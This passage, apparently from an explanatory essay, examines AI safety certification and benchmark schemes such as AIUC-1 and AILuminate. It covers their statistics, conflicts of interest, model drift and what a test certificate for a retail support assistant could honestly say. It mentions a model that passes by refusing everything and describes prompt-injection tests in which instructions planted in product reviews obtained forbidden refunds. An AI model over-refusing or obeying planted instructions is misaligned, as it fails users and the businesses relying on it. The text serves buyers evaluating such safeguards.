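Those rates apply to questions like the ones in the bank, which are much more provocative than those in ordinary use. If 10,000 of a service's million monthly conversations resembled them, the service could barely pass and still give up to about 1,170 bad answers a month in those conversations. The calculation also assumes the scorers make no mistakes and the provider hasn't trained the model on the bank. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and has no rule that keeps those questions out of the final test.

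A single overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. The standard requires only 20 questions on privacy infringement. A random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would use up only ten of its 100 permitted failures. A retailer worried about leaked addresses should ask for the privacy results separately.

The standard includes a check against models that pass by refusing everything. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. AILuminate has no such check, and MLCommons concedes that a system could avoid all hazardous replies while producing nothing useful, though it considers this an outlier.

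AILuminate gives grades instead of a pass or fail. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines most of these grades by comparison with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models.

| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
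| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

If the reference gives violating replies to 3% of prompts, a system that does so for 4.5% is still "Good". If MLCommons then adopted a better reference, the same system could drop to "Fair" without having changed. MLCommons also explains "Good" inconsistently, describing it in one FAQ answer as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level. A buyer would probably understand these quite differently.

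"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed threshold. On 12,000 prompts it allows at most 11 violating replies, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the violation rate. None of the 15 systems in the first published results, all from 2024, earned it. Two Mistral models rose from "Fair" to "Good" when a filter checked their output, so a grade for a bare model may not apply to an application built on it.

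A good grade is also weak evidence that a system will resist attacks, because the standard prompts are only unsophisticated or moderately deceptive. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, and none of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

AIUC-1 has no comparable headline number, because certification depends on conforming to its list of controls. The retailer would have to look for failure rates in the audit report, which includes the technical test results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin, which sells an AI agent for customer service, advises buyers to ask for this report and not just the badge.

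### Who writes, tests, certifies and insures

Zeltser makes three criticisms of how AIUC-1 works. The first is that it doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which of their products, tools and data the audit covers. A vendor could certify an assistant that only answers questions about delivery, then sell the retailer a version that issues refunds.

Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and those that promise a fast and easy audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's security controls. Vendors choose their laboratory under Common Criteria too, but a national body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba qualified by carrying out an audit while AIUC observed.

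Zeltser considers the third problem the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

The certification process adds another conflict of interest. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written from inside Schellman, the first authorised auditor, describes how AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards, helps to close them, and then tests the result. Someone who helped to design a safeguard may be slow to notice that it is inadequate, and financial auditors have rules against checking their own work for a similar reason. Testing after the fixes also affects the results, because repeating the same attacks tests those fixes but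 reveals little about other weaknesses. A buyer should ask for the results from before the fixes and ask whether the retest used new attacks.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is reasonable, since neither credit rating agencies nor ordinary certifiers have the same exposure, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a press release about a company that makes voice agents, credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC would lose future business after a bad year but much less of its own money. Insurance also protects only against losses that the policy covers and somebody notices, and if an agent gives a customer's address to a stranger,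 there may never be a claim.

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001, national accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and the certifiers audit companies. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers (ISO, 2025). Separating these roles protects the audit's independence, but the audit doesn't measure what the AI does.

Industry influences the requirements of several schemes. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, which covers their own services. Employees of AI vendors helped develop AILuminate. MLCommons points to its open process and sees little long-term incentive to cheat, but a grade that helps sell products does seem to create one. Hidden prompts are better protection against cheating, and MLCommons doesn't reveal them even to a vendor that wants to know why it did badly.

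### From report to advertisement

Fin calls an AIUC-1 certificate a point-in-time assessment and not a guarantee of safety. CompliancePoint says in *What is AIUC-1* that the certificate shows an organisation is serious about AI governance and has implemented and tested controls. Both descriptions seem fair.

Other descriptions of the certification claim more. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* presents certification as a way to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use, but BSI audits the operational controls, not the agent's behaviour under attack. AIUC's press release claims that more than 5,000 adversarial simulations "proved the robustness" of ElevenLabs' product. Even if none of the 5,000 had succeeded, they would only put an upper bound of about 0.06% on the failure rate for scenarios drawn from the same source.

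AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani makes the strongest claim. In an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, he says auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". An auditor could defend that claim if it named the agent, stated the use and listed the limits. Omitting those details could lead readers to rely on the certificate for any agent in any setting.

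The wording matters more as badges appear more often without their reports. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. This makes certified vendors easier to find, but buyers still have to ask each one which agent AIUC tested.

### Whether certified systems fail less

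Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failures in certified and uncertified AI agents. AIUC-1 is less than two years old, and vendors rarely disclose incidents. The study of Common Criteria certificates by Janovsky and colleagues included no uncertified products, so it does not provide this comparison for conventional products either.

In 2009, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known seal, were more than twice as likely as other sites to be rated untrustworthy by an independent service. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements, seemed to be a modestly good sign. AIUC-1 demands much more work than TRUSTe's seal did, so the same result is unlikely, but the study shows that buyers can't assume a certificate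 attracts the better vendors.

Measuring the effect of certification would take a lot of data. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year, and certification halves that. A study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would also have to separate the effect of certification from existing differences between vendors that seek it and vendors that don't.

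Insurance claims might eventually provide such data. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report from AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure comes from conventional policies that don't mention AI. Insurers often fail to notice these risks, so they probably can't yet count the losses. Some people in the industry consider the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. A published record of claims on certified agents would do more to resolve this disagreement than further warnings.

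### When a result expires

A certificate usually has an expiry date, but the evidence behind it can become outdated much sooner. MLCommons has the strictest rule, under which any change that affects how the system turns a prompt into a reply, even a new temperature setting, makes it a different system. China's standard requires a new assessment after "important" updates, which leaves the provider to decide what is important. AIUC-1 requires new tests at least every three months. If a vendor edits its system prompt every week, it will use about 13 versions between tests, and AIUC will have tested only one of them.

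The retailer does not have to repeat every test after every change. The table shows what each kind of change undermines.

| Change | What the retailer can no longer rely on |
|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | The measured failure rate and the 40-hour attack test |
| New tool, such as one that issues store credit | The $50 limit, until somebody checks that it covers the new tool |
| New document source, such as customer photos with captions | Any result about planted instructions |
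| New attack method, published online | The claim that 40 hours of skilled work found nothing |

A new attack method is the easiest of these to miss, because the assistant stays the same. The issuer therefore has to follow new attacks as well as the vendor's updates.

Sometimes the vendor doesn't know that its model has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the later version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become less capable. But an application that depended on the earlier behaviour would have failed more often.

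In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a way to check from outside whether a service still runs a given model. In *Model Equality Testing*, they collect replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then measure how similar the replies are within each set and across the two sets:

*D* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*A*

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the average similarities between pairs of replies within each set, and *A* is the average similarity between pairs across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random many times and see how often *D* is at least as large.

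With about ten replies per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration to a model about 77% of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the replies from 11 differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. A provider may have innocent reasons for altering a model, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, but a certificate for the original model would not cover the altered one.

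The retailer has no trusted copy of its vendor's model, but it can save replies from the week of the certification tests as the reference. Twenty-five prompts with ten replies each would cost $50 a week at 20 cents a conversation. An alarm would show that something had changed, perhaps only a help page, but not whether the assistant had become worse. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence about rare failures. If an update raised the rate of wrong refunds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the 250 replies would probably look the same as before. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to announce changes in advance.

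### The retailer's certificate, rewritten

The claim "independently certified safe against prompt injection" is too vague. It should name the tester and whoever paid, instead of saying "independently". "Certified" means little without the requirements that the assistant met, and "safe" needs a definition of failure. No vendor can currently guarantee safety against prompt injection, because it has no known complete remedy.

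Suppose the evidence consists of an attack scan, the 40-hour test and a review of the refund code. In the scan, the testing firm ran 400 attacks five times each. Half were messages typed into the chat, and half were instructions planted in product reviews. Two of the planted attacks each produced one forbidden refund. The certificate could then read:

> From 7 to 18 December 2026, Example Testing Ltd, chosen and paid by the vendor, tested support assistant 4.2 in the configuration listed in the annex. We ran 400 prompt injection attacks five times each and checked the payment records. Two attacks, both planted in product reviews, each obtained one refund that the returns policy forbids. The vendor has not changed the assistant since. Two experienced testers then spent 40 hours trying further attacks through the chat, in 1,900 conversations. Nothing came to our attention in that work to suggest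 that a customer can obtain a forbidden refund. Other attacks may succeed. In our opinion, based on a review of the code, the assistant cannot refund more than $50 on an order without staff approval. We did not test whether the assistant discloses customers' data. These results apply until the model, system prompt, tools or document sources change, or until 31 March 2027, whichever comes first.

This version is a weaker advertisement than the original but much more useful to a buyer. The buyer learns that the danger lies in the product reviews, so a shop could stop the assistant from reading them, and that one successful attack costs at most $50 per order. It gives no general success rate, because the 400 attacks are not a random sample of what attackers will try. It also includes the fact that nobody tested for data leaks, though a reader of "certified safe" might assume somebody had.

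A buyer can put the same questions to any certificate, whether it comes from a scanner, a startup or a standards body:

1. Which version did the tester examine, with which model, instructions, tools and documents, and is it the one on sale?
2. What counted as a failure, and did the tester check what the system did or only what it wrote?
3. Where did the inputs come from, how many different ones were there, and how many times did the tester run each?
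4. How many failures did the detector miss when somebody planted known ones?
5. What were the results before any fixes, and did the retest use new attacks?
6. What result would have led the certifier to refuse a certificate, and how often does that happen?
7. Did the vendor commission other tests, and can the buyer see all of them?
8. Who wrote the requirements, who ran the tests, who issued the certificate, and who paid each of them?
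9. Which requirements did the vendor meet with documents alone?
10. What has changed since the test, and who will tell the buyer about the next change?
11. Who bears the loss if a certified system fails, and up to what amount?
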